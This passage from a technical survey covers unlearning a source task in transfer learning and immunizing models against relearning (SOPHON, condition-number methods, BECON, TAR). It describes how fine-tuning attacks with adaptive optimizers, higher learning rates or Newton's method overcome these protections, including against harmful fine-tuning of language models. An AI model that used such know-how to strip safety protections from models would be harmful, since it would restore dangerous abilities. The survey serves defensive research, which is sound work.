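The source images don't have to show anything from the target classes. Suppose the teacher receives a CIFAR-100 picture of a pickup truck and outputs probabilities of 0.80 for truck, 0.15 for automobile and 0.05 for ship. If the unlearned model outputs 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, the divergence is 0.09, and training lowers it by restoring the features that made the picture look like a truck. A picture of a leopard would likewise help restore the features that identify cats. Hinton and colleagues' student model learned about the digit 3 in a similar way, from a teacher's outputs on other digits.

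This gives the owner much more to train on. The target dataset has 500 labels, while the teacher produces ten probabilities for each of 50,000 source images. Nine of the ten can vary freely, which makes 450,000 numbers. Many of them are redundant, but they cover far more kinds of image than the target dataset does.

The same source image therefore goes into both losses, through the source head for forgetting and through the target head for retention. This limits how much the network can forget. To match the teacher, its features must still distinguish a leopard from a pickup truck, though not from a lion if the teacher gives both animals nearly the same target probabilities. The retaining loss may explain part of the 16-point head start that the unlearned model kept on CIFAR-100.

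Distillation on source images probably also works better when the two datasets are similar. CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 both contain small photographs of animals and vehicles. If the source were house numbers and the target were animals, few source images would activate the features the owner wants to protect.

### The trade-off curve

Koh and colleagues repeated disposal with many values of $\lambda$, the weight on the forgetting loss, and plotted each resulting network's relearning accuracy (horizontal axis) and target accuracy (vertical axis). The best networks are at the upper left. As $\lambda$ rises, both accuracies fall, so each method's points form a curve towards the lower left, and a better method has a higher curve.

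The gradient collision loss, combined with distillation on source images, gave a higher curve than the three simple forgetting losses. With the simple losses, target accuracy collapsed while relearning accuracy was still high, so a larger $\lambda$ could not make up for a weak forgetting loss.

The values of $\lambda$ are not comparable between losses, because the losses have different scales. The main experiment in *Disposable Transfer Learning for Source Task Unlearning* used 0.30 for gradient collision and 0.975 for raised cross-entropy. The forgetting loss therefore had 0.43 times the weight of the retaining loss with gradient collision and 39 times with raised cross-entropy.

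An owner with very little target data would also find it hard to choose $\lambda$. Koh and colleagues could measure target accuracy on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images. If an owner had 500 labeled images and set aside 100 for testing, an accuracy of 70 percent would have a standard error of about 4.6 points. That is more than twice the two-point drop in target accuracy that disposal caused in the main experiment.

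Koh and colleagues then kept the gradient collision loss and compared four ways of retaining the target task.

| Retaining method | Images used | How it protects the target task |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation on source images | 50,000 source | Matches the teacher's target probabilities |
| Distillation on target images | 500 target | Matches the teacher's target probabilities |
| Cross-entropy | 500 target | Trains on the correct labels |
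| Gradient projection (A-GEM) | 500 target | Removes the part of a step that would raise the target loss |

At the same relearning accuracy, distillation on either source or target images kept clearly higher target accuracy than cross-entropy or gradient projection. Distillation on target images uses the same 500 images as cross-entropy, so the teacher's probabilities must help even without more images. Koh and colleagues chose to distill on source images because 500 target images can't represent the whole target distribution. The benefit of the extra images evidently outweighed any harm from source knowledge leaking through the teacher.

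### When the gradients conflict

Gradient projection deals directly with conflict between the forgetting loss and the retaining loss. Let $g_f$ and $g_r$ be their respective gradients. A small gradient step of size $\eta$ on one loss changes the other by about $-\eta\, g_f^\top g_r$. If the inner product is negative, the gradients conflict and a forgetting step harms the target task.

The sign of the inner product that triggers projection depends on how a method defines the forget gradient. *MAAT* (2026) ascends the ordinary gradient on the forget data, so it projects when the inner product is positive. In both conventions, raising cross-entropy on source images harms the target task when learning source and target images would move the weights in similar directions. This is likely for shared features such as edges. *Retain-Neutral Surrogates for Min-Max Unlearning* (2026) finds that forget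 and retain gradients are weakly aligned when a model forgets a whole class, but strongly aligned when it forgets random examples. A source task with its own classes is probably closer to the whole-class case.

A-GEM comes from continual learning, where a network learns tasks one after another and should not lose the earlier ones. If $g$ is the gradient for the next step, the method replaces it with

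$$\tilde g = \begin{cases} g & \text{if } g^\top g_r \ge 0, \\[4pt] g - \dfrac{g^\top g_r}{\|g_r\|^2}\, g_r & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Take a network with two weights, a forgetting gradient $g = (3, -4)$ and a retaining gradient $g_r = (1, 2)$:

1. The inner product is $3 \times 1 + (-4) \times 2 = -5$, so the gradients conflict.
2. The squared length of $g_r$ is $1^2 + 2^2 = 5$, so the fraction is $-5/5 = -1$.
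3. The new gradient is $(3, -4) + (1, 2) = (4, -2)$.
4. Its inner product with $g_r$ is $4 - 4 = 0$, so a small step no longer changes the retaining loss.

With a learning rate of 0.01, the original step would lower the forgetting loss by about 0.25 and raise the retaining loss by 0.05. The projected step lowers the forgetting loss by 0.20 and leaves the retaining loss unchanged.

Projection preserves a share $1 - \cos^2\varphi$ of the forgetting progress, where $\varphi$ is the angle between the two gradients. This share is 80 percent in this example and zero if the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, so projection can't resolve a complete conflict. *Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning* (2026) proves a similar result for single directions in a weight matrix, where any update that improves one aim worsens the other if the conflict is strong. *How Hard Can It Be?* shows that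 the inner product also determines the smallest loss of retained performance needed for a given amount of forgetting.

Koh and colleagues found no clear difference between A-GEM and plain cross-entropy. They attribute this to the small target dataset, because a gradient from 500 images protects performance only on those images. Projection also removes only one direction from the update, so a network with 11 million weights can still get worse on new images in many other ways.

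The paper's adaptation of A-GEM may be another reason. It takes $g$ to be the gradient of the combined loss, which already includes the retaining term. In the example above with $\lambda = 0.3$, the combined gradient is $0.7 \times (1, 2) + 0.3 \times (3, -4) = (1.6, 0.2)$. Its inner product with $g_r$ is 2, so the method changes nothing and the step is the same as with cross-entropy. At $\lambda = 0.6$ the inner product is negative (−1), so the method projects the gradient.

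*PURGE* (2026) projects the forget gradient itself and computes the retaining gradient from cross-entropy plus distillation. Koh and colleagues did not try this combination. If the distillation used source images, the combination would avoid both weaknesses, but the protection would still hold only for small steps.

### Newer ways to reduce conflict

*Gradient Surgery for One-shot Unlearning on Generative Model* (Bae, Kim and colleagues, 2023) brought gradient projection from multi-task learning to unlearning in the same year as Koh and colleagues' paper. Work from 2025 and 2026 has taken this further, but with forget sets much smaller than a source task.

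Patel and Qiu (2025), in *Learning to Unlearn while Retaining*, avoid explicit projection. At each step they make a trial update on the retain set, measure the forgetting loss at the resulting weights, and use that value to update the original weights:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathcal{L}_r(\theta) + \mathcal{L}_f\big(\theta - \alpha \nabla \mathcal{L}_r(\theta)\big) \;\approx\; \min_\theta\; \mathcal{L}_r + \mathcal{L}_f - \alpha\, \nabla \mathcal{L}_f^\top \nabla \mathcal{L}_r.$$

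The last term lowers the loss at weights where the two gradients agree, so that training on the retain set doesn't undo the forgetting. With the gradients from the worked example and $\alpha = 0.01$, the conflict adds 0.05 to the loss. The gradient collision loss, by contrast, lowers inner products between source examples.

Patel and Qiu measured each method's average gap from a retrained model. When they removed a random tenth of CIFAR-10, their method's gap was 0.89 points, compared with 1.62 for the best of eight earlier methods. The advantage was less consistent for larger forget sets. When they removed half of CIFAR-10, their method's gap was 2.62, larger than the 2.18 for SalUn, the method from Fan and colleagues' paper. When they removed half of CIFAR-100, their method had the smallest gap, 8.07, but its accuracy on the retained training images was 87.18 percent, compared with 99.99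 percent for the retrained model.

In *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026) study retained examples that closely resemble the forgotten ones. They trained a network to sort CIFAR-100 images into 20 broad categories, then made it forget aquarium fish while still recognizing four other kinds of fish. All five kinds share the label "fish", so the conflict between forgetting and retaining also affects the classification head, unlike in Koh and colleagues' setup, which has separate heads.

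Their first phase raises the loss on aquarium fish while holding the loss on the 95 unrelated classes at its original value. If $c(\theta)$ is the change in that second loss, the network minimizes

$$-\mathcal{L}_f(\theta) + \nu\, c(\theta) + \frac{\mu}{2}\, c(\theta)^2,$$

and after each step $\nu$ increases by $\mu\, c(\theta)$. If the unrelated classes get worse, their weight grows automatically. This is one alternative to adding two losses with a fixed weight. An owner could set a limit on the distillation loss and let $\nu$ do the work of $\lambda$.

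The second phase repairs the network's performance on the other fish. It trains on them after removing the parts of their gradient that lie along the gradients of the forget set and the unrelated classes. Cheng and colleagues found that ordinary projection unexpectedly fails here, because accuracy on aquarium fish gradually rises again even though the average loss on them stays constant. Suppose four forgotten images each have a loss of 5. If training on similar fish changes these losses to 0.1, 0.1, 9.9 and 9.9, the average is still 5, but the network now recognizes two of the four.

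To prevent this, they also penalize changes in the distribution of the losses. They sort the old and new losses into two lists and take the root of the average squared difference between them, which is the Wasserstein-2 distance. In the example, this distance is 4.9, although the average loss has not changed.

With this penalty, test accuracy on aquarium fish fell from 90.00 to 2.33 percent, while accuracy on the other fish fell only from 80.00 to 78.17 percent. GDR, an earlier method that also corrects conflicting gradients, scored 8.67 percent on aquarium fish and only 22.33 percent on the others. Without the penalty, the two-phase method scored 14.33 percent on aquarium fish and 87.00 percent on the others, so here too, more complete forgetting came with lower accuracy on the retained data. Separating similar groups of faces was harder. Accuracy fell from 81.37 to 25.48 percent on the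 forgotten group and from 89.93 to 75.05 percent on the most similar retained group.

The aquarium fish make up 500 training images, and the retained classes have 49,500. Koh and colleagues' problem is almost exactly the reverse.

Huang and colleagues work with several tasks on a shared network, which is closer to having a source and a target task. They freeze the original weights and add a trainable low-rank matrix, which can change the weights along only a few directions. Each task gets its own subspace of these directions, and a penalty pushes the subspaces towards right angles. The method then removes the part of the forget gradient that lies along the retain gradients. It does this in turn for three groups of retained labels: other images on other tasks, other images on the forgotten task, and the forgotten images on other tasks. A later step can bring back part of what an earlier one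 removed, so only the last is sure to hold exactly.

In one experiment, the network had to forget how surfaces are oriented in a tenth of its indoor photographs, but still label the objects and estimate depth in the same photographs. Its accuracy on orientation in those photographs fell from 67.4 to 54.9 percent, near the retrained model's 57.8 percent. Its scores rose slightly on objects, from 93.4 to 94.6 percent, and on depth, from 86.0 to 87.6 percent.

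Huang and colleagues combine such results into a score that measures how far a model deviates from the retrained model on what it should forget and from the original model on everything else, so lower is better. Unlearning a source task has a similar two-part goal. When the network had to forget a tenth of the images for all three tasks, the method scored 22.0 percent, compared with 28.6 percent for the best earlier method. Removing the protection for other images on the same task raised the score to 164.4 percent. The full method's score stayed between about 20 and 25 percent as the forget set grew to half of the images, while one earlier method exceeded 200 percent.

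This stability is encouraging, but even at half the data there is still one retained image for each forgotten one. With 500 target images, all three methods would compute their retaining gradients from the same few images and face the problem that made A-GEM no better than cross-entropy. An owner could replace the methods' retaining losses with distillation on source images. It is more doubtful that a low-rank change could remove a whole source task, since it leaves most directions in the original weights unchanged.

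### When forgetting helps the target task

Some source knowledge may harm the target task, an effect known as negative transfer. Removing this knowledge would both help the model forget the source task and improve its performance on the target task. In *What Happens to the Source Domain in Transfer Learning?*, Alnouri and Alsallakh (2023) found that an image model's remaining knowledge of its old classes can interfere with learning and recognizing new ones.

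*Phase Transitions in Transfer Learning for High-Dimensional Perceptrons* (2021) analyzes a very simple network that copies some share of the source weights. Copying helps only if the two tasks are similar enough. With squared loss and no penalty on large weights, the best share jumps from none to all at that similarity threshold, so keeping only part of the source weights is never best. Real networks have many features, some of which may help while others interfere.

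Jiang, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested selective forgetting during fine-tuning in *Graceful Forgetting in Generative Language Models*. They had no access to the pre-training data, so they had the model answer questions from other tasks and treated its answers as samples of what it knew. They scored each answer by how far the weights would be from those that suit the target task after a training step on that answer, counting the weights most important to the target task more heavily. During fine-tuning, they applied gradient ascent to one high-scoring answer for every seven target examples.

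With a Llama model of about a billion parameters, forgetting one other task improved the target in 18 of 20 combinations. For example, forgetting dentistry raised accuracy on mathematics problems from 19.71 to about 21.8 percent. In the two exceptions, the target was dentistry, which lost 4 to 5 percent of its accuracy when the model forgot elementary science or psychology. Forgetting a mixture of the other tasks improved all five targets and raised average accuracy from 39.12 to 40.91 percent. With a model of 8 billion parameters, the target improved in 17 of 20 combinations, though some of the smaller gains may be due to chance.

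The benefit depended on when the forgetting happened. When Jiang and colleagues did all of it before fine-tuning, performance on most target tasks got worse. Accuracy on science questions fell by 65.6 percent of its original value when the model forgot mathematics first, probably because the forgetting damaged general abilities that fine-tuning needed. Disposal avoids this risk because it comes after fine-tuning, but an owner could also try alternating between forgetting and fine-tuning. The forgetting was not always thorough. Accuracy on the forgotten task dropped by nearly 100 percent in about half of the combinations, but by much less in others.

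Koh and colleagues' results show little sign of negative transfer. No forgetting loss raised target accuracy by even half a point in any of their three experiments. If source training harmed the target task in some respects, the harm was small compared with the benefit.

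## Making the source task hard to learn again

The losses described so far are designed to remove information about the source task from the features. An owner can also lower relearning accuracy by moving the weights to a point where fine-tuning on the source task is slow or fails. Researchers call this immunization. The features may still contain source information, but an ordinary training run can't use it.

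Most work on making a task hard to learn is meant to prevent misuse. The network keeps the large task it was pre-trained on, and the blocked task is a smaller one that it usually hasn't learned yet. An owner who wants a network to forget its source task instead needs to keep a small target task and block a large source task that the network has already learned well.

### Non-transferable learning

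The idea began with networks that work on one kind of image and fail on another. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Transferable Learning*, trained such networks with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{keep}} - \min\big(1,\; 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{block}}\, D\big).$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{keep}}$ and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{block}}$ are the classification losses on the kept and blocked images. (Wang and colleagues call the kept images the source, the opposite of the usage here.) The cap of 1 stops the blocked images from dominating training. $D$ grows with the distance between the features of the two kinds of image, which Wang and colleagues measure by the maximum mean discrepancy. If the features of all kept images were at one point and those of all blocked images at another, a distance $d$ away, this discrepancy would be $2 - 2e^{-d^2}$. It is 0 when the points coincide,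 1.26 at a distance of 1, and close to 2 when they are far apart.

They added $D$ because raising the classification loss alone might change only the last layer, which an attacker could repair with a few labeled images. The simple forgetting losses have the same weakness.

On five digit datasets, accuracy on the blocked images fell to about 10 percent, no better than guessing, while accuracy on the kept images fell by only 1 or 2 percent. For example, a network trained on digits with varied backgrounds normally recognized 97.0 percent of plain digits, but only 11.7 percent after this training.

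Fine-tuning undid the protection. *SOPHON* (Deng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) used the method to block CIFAR-10, then fine-tuned the whole network on CIFAR-10. Accuracy rose from 10.3 to 84.4 percent in 20 passes over the data, compared with 84.8 percent for an unprotected network. Training only a new last layer gave the protected network higher accuracy than the unprotected one, 56.2 percent against 44.5. Pushing the two kinds of image apart had evidently left the network with features that were still useful for classifying the blocked images.

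### Simulating the attacker

SOPHON, the method of Deng and colleagues, includes fine-tuning in the training objective. If $\phi$ is a fine-tuning procedure and $\phi(\theta)$ the weights it produces, the owner minimizes

$$\mu\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{keep}}(\theta) - \mathbb{E}_{\phi}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{block}}(\phi(\theta))\big],$$

where $\mu$ sets the weight of the kept task. No formula gives the result of fine-tuning, so SOPHON simulates it in an inner loop:

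1. Copy the current weights and pick a random learning rate and batch size. The copy either keeps its last layer or gets a new one.
2. Fine-tune the copy for 50 steps on images of the blocked task. After each step, measure its performance on other images of that task.
3. Combine the 50 measurements into a suppression loss, and change the original weights so that future copies do worse.
4. Train the original weights on the kept task with ordinary cross-entropy.

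Deng and colleagues repeat this 800 times with three simulated attackers each time, for a total of 120,000 simulated fine-tuning steps. An exact gradient for step 3 would have to pass through all the fine-tuning steps and include second derivatives, so they approximate it by computing the gradient at the copy's weights and applying it to the original weights.

To suppress the source task, Deng and colleagues minimize $-\log(1-q)$, where $q$ is the probability the network gives the correct class. The slope of this loss with respect to that class's logit has size $q$, so it shrinks as the network gets worse at the task. Cross-entropy with its sign reversed has a slope of size $1-q$, which is largest on images the network already gets wrong, and training with it became unstable or broke down. At $q = 0.01$, the two slopes have sizes 0.01 and 0.99. Deng and colleagues' alternative, the uniform-output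 loss, also has a slope that shrinks.

The main experiments used CAFormer, a network with 54 million weights. The kept task was ImageNette, which consists of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. The defender and the attacker each had half of the blocked task's training images. The table gives percent accuracy on the blocked task after 20 passes.

| Blocked task | From random weights | Unprotected network | SOPHON network |
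|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 62.7 | 84.9 | 14.3 |
| CINIC-10, an extension of CIFAR-10 | 51.3 | 74.4 | 8.8 |
| STL-10 | 46.3 | 71.7 | 11.0 |
| MNIST, handwritten digits | 98.4 | 99.0 | 11.8 |
| House numbers | 84.8 | 93.2 | 19.6 |

Fine-tuning the protected network therefore worked much worse than training from random weights. Accuracy on ImageNette fell from 99.6 percent to between 96.2 and 97.8. Results were similar for four other architectures with CIFAR-10 blocked, which reached at most 18.0 percent accuracy on it. Deng and colleagues also protected an image generator trained on CIFAR-100 against learning to generate faces from two collections. After 20 passes over one collection, its error was 0.705, compared with 0.479 for a generator trained from random weights.

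These results used a standard optimizer, gradient descent with momentum. Optimizers that adapt the step size for each weight did much better. After 20 passes, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 50.2 percent with Adam and 56.4 percent with Adadelta, and still rising. After 30 more passes, it reached 75.6 and 78.8 percent. For comparison, the same optimizers had reached 63.5 and 64.4 percent from random weights in 20 passes, and 89.9 and 87.3 percent from the unprotected network. The longer runs therefore recovered 46 percent of the advantage of pre-training with Adam and 63 percent with Adadelta. SOPHON had used Adam in all its simulated attacks, but each lasted only 50 steps.

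The protection also depended on the learning rate. With momentum, it held at four of the five rates tested. At the highest rate, SOPHON made almost no difference. The protected network averaged 39.2 percent and the unprotected one 41.9 percent, with very large differences between runs.

### Slowing gradient descent

The condition number helps explain why some tasks take so long to learn. For a matrix, it is the largest singular value divided by the smallest nonzero one. For the Hessian of a bowl-shaped loss, it is the sharpest curvature divided by the gentlest:

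$$\kappa = \frac{\sigma_{\max}}{\sigma_{\min}}.$$

Take a loss with two weights, $\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}(a w_1^2 + b w_2^2)$, where $a$ is larger than $b$. Gradient descent changes them by

$$w_1 \leftarrow (1-\eta a)\,w_1, \qquad w_2 \leftarrow (1-\eta b)\,w_2.$$

If $\eta$ is above $2/a$, each step moves $w_1$ past the minimum to a point farther from it than before, and training diverges. The steep direction therefore limits the learning rate, which slows progress along the gentle direction. With $\eta = 1/a$, $w_1$ reaches zero in one step, and $w_2$ is multiplied by $1 - 1/\kappa$ at each step. Reducing $w_2$ to a hundredth of its starting value takes 7 steps if $\kappa$ is 2, 459 steps if it is 100, and about 46,000 if it is 10,000.

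Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, use this to define an immunized model. Its features must make the condition number much larger for the blocked task than the raw inputs do, without making it larger for the kept task, and performance on the kept task must stay competitive. They analyze a linear feature extractor $\theta$ on which an attacker trains a new linear head with squared error. The Hessian for the head is then

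$$H = \theta^\top K \theta, \qquad K = X^\top X,$$

where the rows of $X$ are the input examples.

Suppose two input features have $K = \mathrm{diag}(100, 1)$ for the blocked task and $K = \mathrm{diag}(1, 100)$ for the kept task. Both condition numbers are 100. If the extractor multiplies the first feature by 10, the Hessians become $\mathrm{diag}(10{,}000, 1)$ and $\mathrm{diag}(100, 100)$. The blocked task now has a condition number of 10,000, and the kept task has the ideal value of 1. If both tasks had the same $K$, every change would affect them equally, and immunization would be impossible. Zheng and colleagues show that success depends on the angles between the two datasets' main directions of variation. CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 contain similar photographs, and that similarity could be an obstacle for such a source and target.

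To find such an extractor, they add two penalties to the kept task's loss. For a matrix of full rank with singular values $\sigma_i$, these simplify to

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{well}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\sigma_{\max}^2 - \overline{\sigma^2}\big), \qquad \mathcal{R}_{\text{ill}} = \frac{2}{\overline{\sigma^2} - \sigma_{\min}^2},$$

where $\overline{\sigma^2}$ is the average of the squared singular values. $\mathcal{R}_{\text{well}}$ applies to the kept task and is zero when all singular values are equal. $\mathcal{R}_{\text{ill}}$ applies to the blocked task and falls as the singular values spread out. For singular values of 3 and 1 the penalties are 2 and 0.5, and for 5 and 1 they are 6 and 0.17. Small enough gradient steps on either penalty alone provably move the condition number in the intended direction, if the relevant extreme singular value is unique. The proof doesn't cover training on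 both penalties and the task loss together.

In a linear model of house prices, this training raised the blocked task's condition number 19-fold and cut the kept task's to about a twentieth. The method also worked on all 90 pairs of tasks made from handwritten digits. In deep networks pre-trained on ImageNet, Zheng and colleagues changed only the last layers and blocked either a dataset of car models or Country211, another image classification dataset.

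| Network | Blocked task | Change in blocked task's condition number | Change in kept task's condition number | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Cars | × 2.4 | × 0.70 | 68.24 → 62.36 |
| ResNet-18 | Country211 | × 3.3 | × 0.40 | 68.24 → 65.01 |
| Vision transformer | Cars | × 7.9 | × 0.32 | 81.78 → 82.79 |
| Vision transformer | Country211 | × 20.9 | × 0.70 | 81.78 → 83.17 |

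New heads did learn the car models more slowly, but in the two-weight example the number of steps grows roughly in proportion to $\kappa$, so a factor of 2.4 would mean only a modest delay. The theory also assumes that the attacker trains only a new head. An attacker who fine-tunes the whole network changes the features, which also changes the Hessian.

### Why a large condition number is not enough

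Zheng and colleagues rely on an upper bound on the distance between the weights and the minimum after $t$ steps. This bound falls slowly when $\kappa$ is large, but Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) point out in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* that the actual distance can fall much faster.

The two-weight example shows how large the gap can be. Let $a = 100$ and $b = 1$, so $\kappa = 100$, and start with both weights at 1. The loss is 50.5. One step with $\eta = 0.01$ brings $w_1$ to 0 and $w_2$ to 0.99, and the loss falls to 0.49. Training needs hundreds more steps to reach the exact minimum, but the first step already removes 99 percent of the loss, and the remainder would matter little to an attacker.

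Nguyen and colleagues therefore derive a lower limit on the remaining loss. With $\mathcal{L}^*$ for the lowest possible loss and a very small learning rate, it is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta_{t+1}) - \mathcal{L}^* \ge \Big(1-\frac{1}{\kappa}\Big)^{t+1}\big(\mathcal{L}(\theta_0)-\mathcal{L}^*\big) - \frac{\eta}{2}\Big(1-\frac{\sigma_{\min}\eta}{2}\Big)\sum_{i=0}^{t}\Big(1-\frac{1}{\kappa}\Big)^{t-i}\|\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta_i)\|^2.$$

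(The printed formula starts the sum at $i=1$, but the recursion in the proof gives $i=0$.) A large $\kappa$ keeps the first term high, but large gradients can cancel it. Slow learning is guaranteed only if the gradients are also small, that is, if the attacker starts on a plateau. The proof assumes a bowl-shaped loss, so it can guide the design of a method for real networks but doesn't guarantee that they will learn slowly.

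Their method, BECON, creates a plateau by penalizing the progress an attacker could make in one step of fixed length $\rho$:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) - \mathcal{L}\Big(\theta - \rho\,\frac{\nabla\mathcal{L}}{\|\nabla\mathcal{L}\|}\Big) \approx \rho\,\|\nabla\mathcal{L}\|.$$

The penalty gives more weight to the examples whose loss would change most. It is closely related to the gradient collision loss and has the same weakness, because a perfect fit to the blocked data also gives small gradients. BECON avoids this by also training the model to give safe answers to harmful requests. An owner blocking a source task would need another way to keep the source loss high.

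Computing the Hessian of a language model is infeasible, so BECON uses gradients to estimate the largest and smallest curvature. It splits each batch of harmful examples into small groups and computes the gradient of each group. The largest squared gradient length gives a lower bound on the largest curvature, and the smallest gives an upper bound on the smallest curvature. Both bounds hold up to a constant and for an approximate Hessian. Training raises the largest squared length and lowers the smallest.

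To test the two parts, Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with 7 billion parameters on 1,000 examples, a fifth of them harmful. Afterwards, the unprotected model gave harmful answers to 23.94 percent of malicious requests. Increasing the condition number alone reduced this to 20.13 percent, the plateau penalty alone to 10.40 percent, and both together to 3.72 percent.

An attacker who can download the weights can train longer and only on harmful examples. The next table shows the percentage of harmful answers after such attacks, with two earlier defenses for comparison.

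| Passes over the harmful data | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BECON | 1.00 | 3.43 | 27.47 | 50.21 | 52.50 |
| RepNoise | 13.02 | 16.31 | 15.74 | 43.35 | 55.79 |
| TAR | 42.63 | 50.64 | 54.51 | 55.08 | 54.94 |

BECON is clearly the best at 5 passes, RepNoise is better at 20, and by 100 passes the three methods hardly differ. Raising the learning rate has a similar effect to adding passes. Five passes at five times the learning rate raised BECON's score from 1.00 to 34.33 percent. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that their method slows harmful fine-tuning "rather than preventing it".

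They also tested BECON on knowledge a model had already learned, which is closer to forgetting a source task. They unlearned hazardous biology knowledge in another language model, with and without BECON's extra terms, and then fine-tuned both versions on the forgotten material. After three passes, accuracy had risen from 26 to 51 percent without BECON but stayed at 26 percent with it. In a test with 60 relearning examples, accuracy was 63 percent without BECON and 36 percent with it.

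Immunization made the model worse at ordinary tasks. Accuracy on easy science questions fell from 76.30 to 71.74 percent, and after fine-tuning on school mathematics, the immunized model scored 15.97 percent, compared with 18.17 percent without immunization.

### Obstruction is not removal

The main objection to all these methods is that they may make information hard to reach without removing it. This is certainly true in the linear example above, where the extractor multiplies one feature by 10. No information is lost, so the best possible head is exactly as accurate as before. Zheng and colleagues use this property to show that an invertible linear extractor can't harm the kept task, but it also means that such an extractor can't remove information about the blocked task.

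SOPHON's results suggest the same for real networks. After long training on CIFAR-10, the protected network scored 12 to 14 points higher than a network trained from random weights, so it had apparently kept something useful for CIFAR-10. The advantage probably came from general features learned on ImageNette, since the network had to keep that task.

Some failed attacks also showed signs that the protected network still held information about the classes. With the lowest learning rates, it scored about 1 percent on CIFAR-10, far below the 10 percent expected from guessing. To be wrong so consistently, it must distinguish the classes at least roughly. For example, it could label every animal a truck and every vehicle a cat.

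Information that was never learned seems to be harder to restore. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared defenses on hazardous biology questions by counting the training steps an attacker needed to reach 60 percent accuracy. At a very low learning rate, a model protected with TAR had hardly improved after 510 steps, but at a rate 30 times higher it reached 60 percent in only 66. A model pre-trained on data without most of the hazardous material needed 126 steps at that higher rate, more than most of the other defenses. It was a different base model, so the comparison is rough.

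The objection also applies to Koh and colleagues' gradient collision loss, which creates a plateau for the source task and can increase curvature. Part of the drop in relearning accuracy they measured may come from slower learning rather than lost information. A longer run with another optimizer could distinguish the two.

An owner who only wants to prevent reuse can argue that removal is unnecessary. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) distinguishes strong resistance, where no amount of fine-tuning makes the model harmful, from weak resistance, where making it harmful takes more training steps than the attacker can run. A company with a private dataset needs only weak resistance, because a competitor who finds that fine-tuning the network is slower than training from random weights will train from random weights and gain nothing from the company's data.

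Whether this reply works depends on how much the competitor would gain. Deng and colleagues' persistent attacker gained 12 to 14 points of accuracy but needed about ten times as many passes as training from scratch. With 25,000 small images, that takes little compute, and the competitor may have no other way to get those points. When the source is a private collection of hundreds of millions of images, the head start could be worth far more than ten fine-tuning runs.

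Rosati and colleagues also prove a limit for a broad class of methods that work by slowing training: an attacker with enough knowledge can restore fast learning, and the work required grows only linearly with model size. They therefore consider such methods useful against accidental or casual misuse, but not secure against a determined attacker. By that standard, obstruction is a reasonable choice for a company that wants to discourage copying, but a poor one if the owner must keep a dangerous ability out of reach. It also would not satisfy an order to erase the source data, because the data's influence remains in the weights.

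For the same reason, a single relearning score is weak evidence. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* recommends testing learning rates from too low to learn anything to high enough to ruin the model, with many passes over a large dataset. It also recommends testing attacks designed with knowledge of the defense, such as Newton's method against defenses that assume ordinary gradient descent. On the two-weight loss, Newton's method divides each slope by its curvature and reaches the minimum in one step, whatever the condition number.

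### Blocking one task or all of them

A broad source dataset helps with many tasks, including some its owner never thought of. SOPHON simulates attacks on one named task at a time, and in each test the attacker's images came from the same collection as the defender's. The paper's conference reviewers noted that it was unclear how the results would generalize to untested domains. Nguyen and colleagues also warn that their protection may weaken when the harmful behavior differs from the examples used for immunization.

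Some losses cover more than one task on the same images. Deng and colleagues' loss $-\log(1-q)$ needs labels and blocks only the task those labels define. In their example, a network is blocked from recognizing race in photographs of faces but can still recognize gender. The uniform-output loss uses no labels, so they expect it to block every classification of those images. Zheng and colleagues' penalty also needs only the images. An owner could use either of these label-free methods to cover any relabeling of the source dataset.

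But source training also helps with very different images, as Koh and colleagues showed in tests on house numbers. Making the CIFAR-100 images hard to learn again would not necessarily do the same for house numbers.

One way to cover unknown tasks is to generate them. Wang and colleagues' second version of non-transferable learning needs no blocked images, because a generator produces variations of the kept images, some closer to the originals than others, and the network is trained to fail on them. In most of their digit tests, accuracy on real collections outside the kept one fell to 21 percent or less, though in one case it was 39.2 percent. An owner could use such images in SOPHON's simulated attacks, but variations on 500 target images may not resemble the tasks a competitor cares about.

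The other way is to slow down all fine-tuning. Rosati and colleagues change the weights so that the model's outputs stay almost the same but the curvature becomes extremely large. Any learning rate low enough to be stable is then too low to have much effect. In their tests with language models of 8 and 20 billion parameters, ordinary fine-tuning broke the model at every learning rate they tried once the change was large enough. The method needs no list of tasks and no source data. However, it stops customers from adapting the model even for harmless purposes. A company protecting its dataset may accept or even prefer this, but an owner who wants to remove one dangerous ability would lose much of the reason for publishing the weights.

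## Distilling into a new network and training for later removal

Editing a transfer-learned model's weights may leave some of the source task in them. The model's owner can instead distill the wanted behavior into a new network that never saw the source data, or decide before training which part of the network to delete later.

### Distilling into an untrained network

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that the starting weights matter even when a model's outputs are right. They trained a 100-million-parameter language model on a billion tokens (words or pieces of words) each of English and Korean. They trained another model of the same design on only the English text, to serve as the retrained model for forgetting Korean. Then they distilled this English-only model into two students, using both English and Korean text. One student started from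 the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights.

Both students matched the teacher's outputs almost perfectly. But when Lee and colleagues fine-tuned them on Korean, the student that had started from the bilingual weights learned it much faster than the other, which learned about as slowly as the teacher. A network can therefore behave almost exactly like the retrained model and still hold the forgotten skill in its weights.

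An owner normally has no retrained model to use as a teacher, so Lee and colleagues also tried suppressing Korean in the bilingual model with an ordinary unlearning method and distilling the result into a randomly initialized network. This slowed relearning with all three unlearning methods they tried, in some cases almost to the retrained model's speed.

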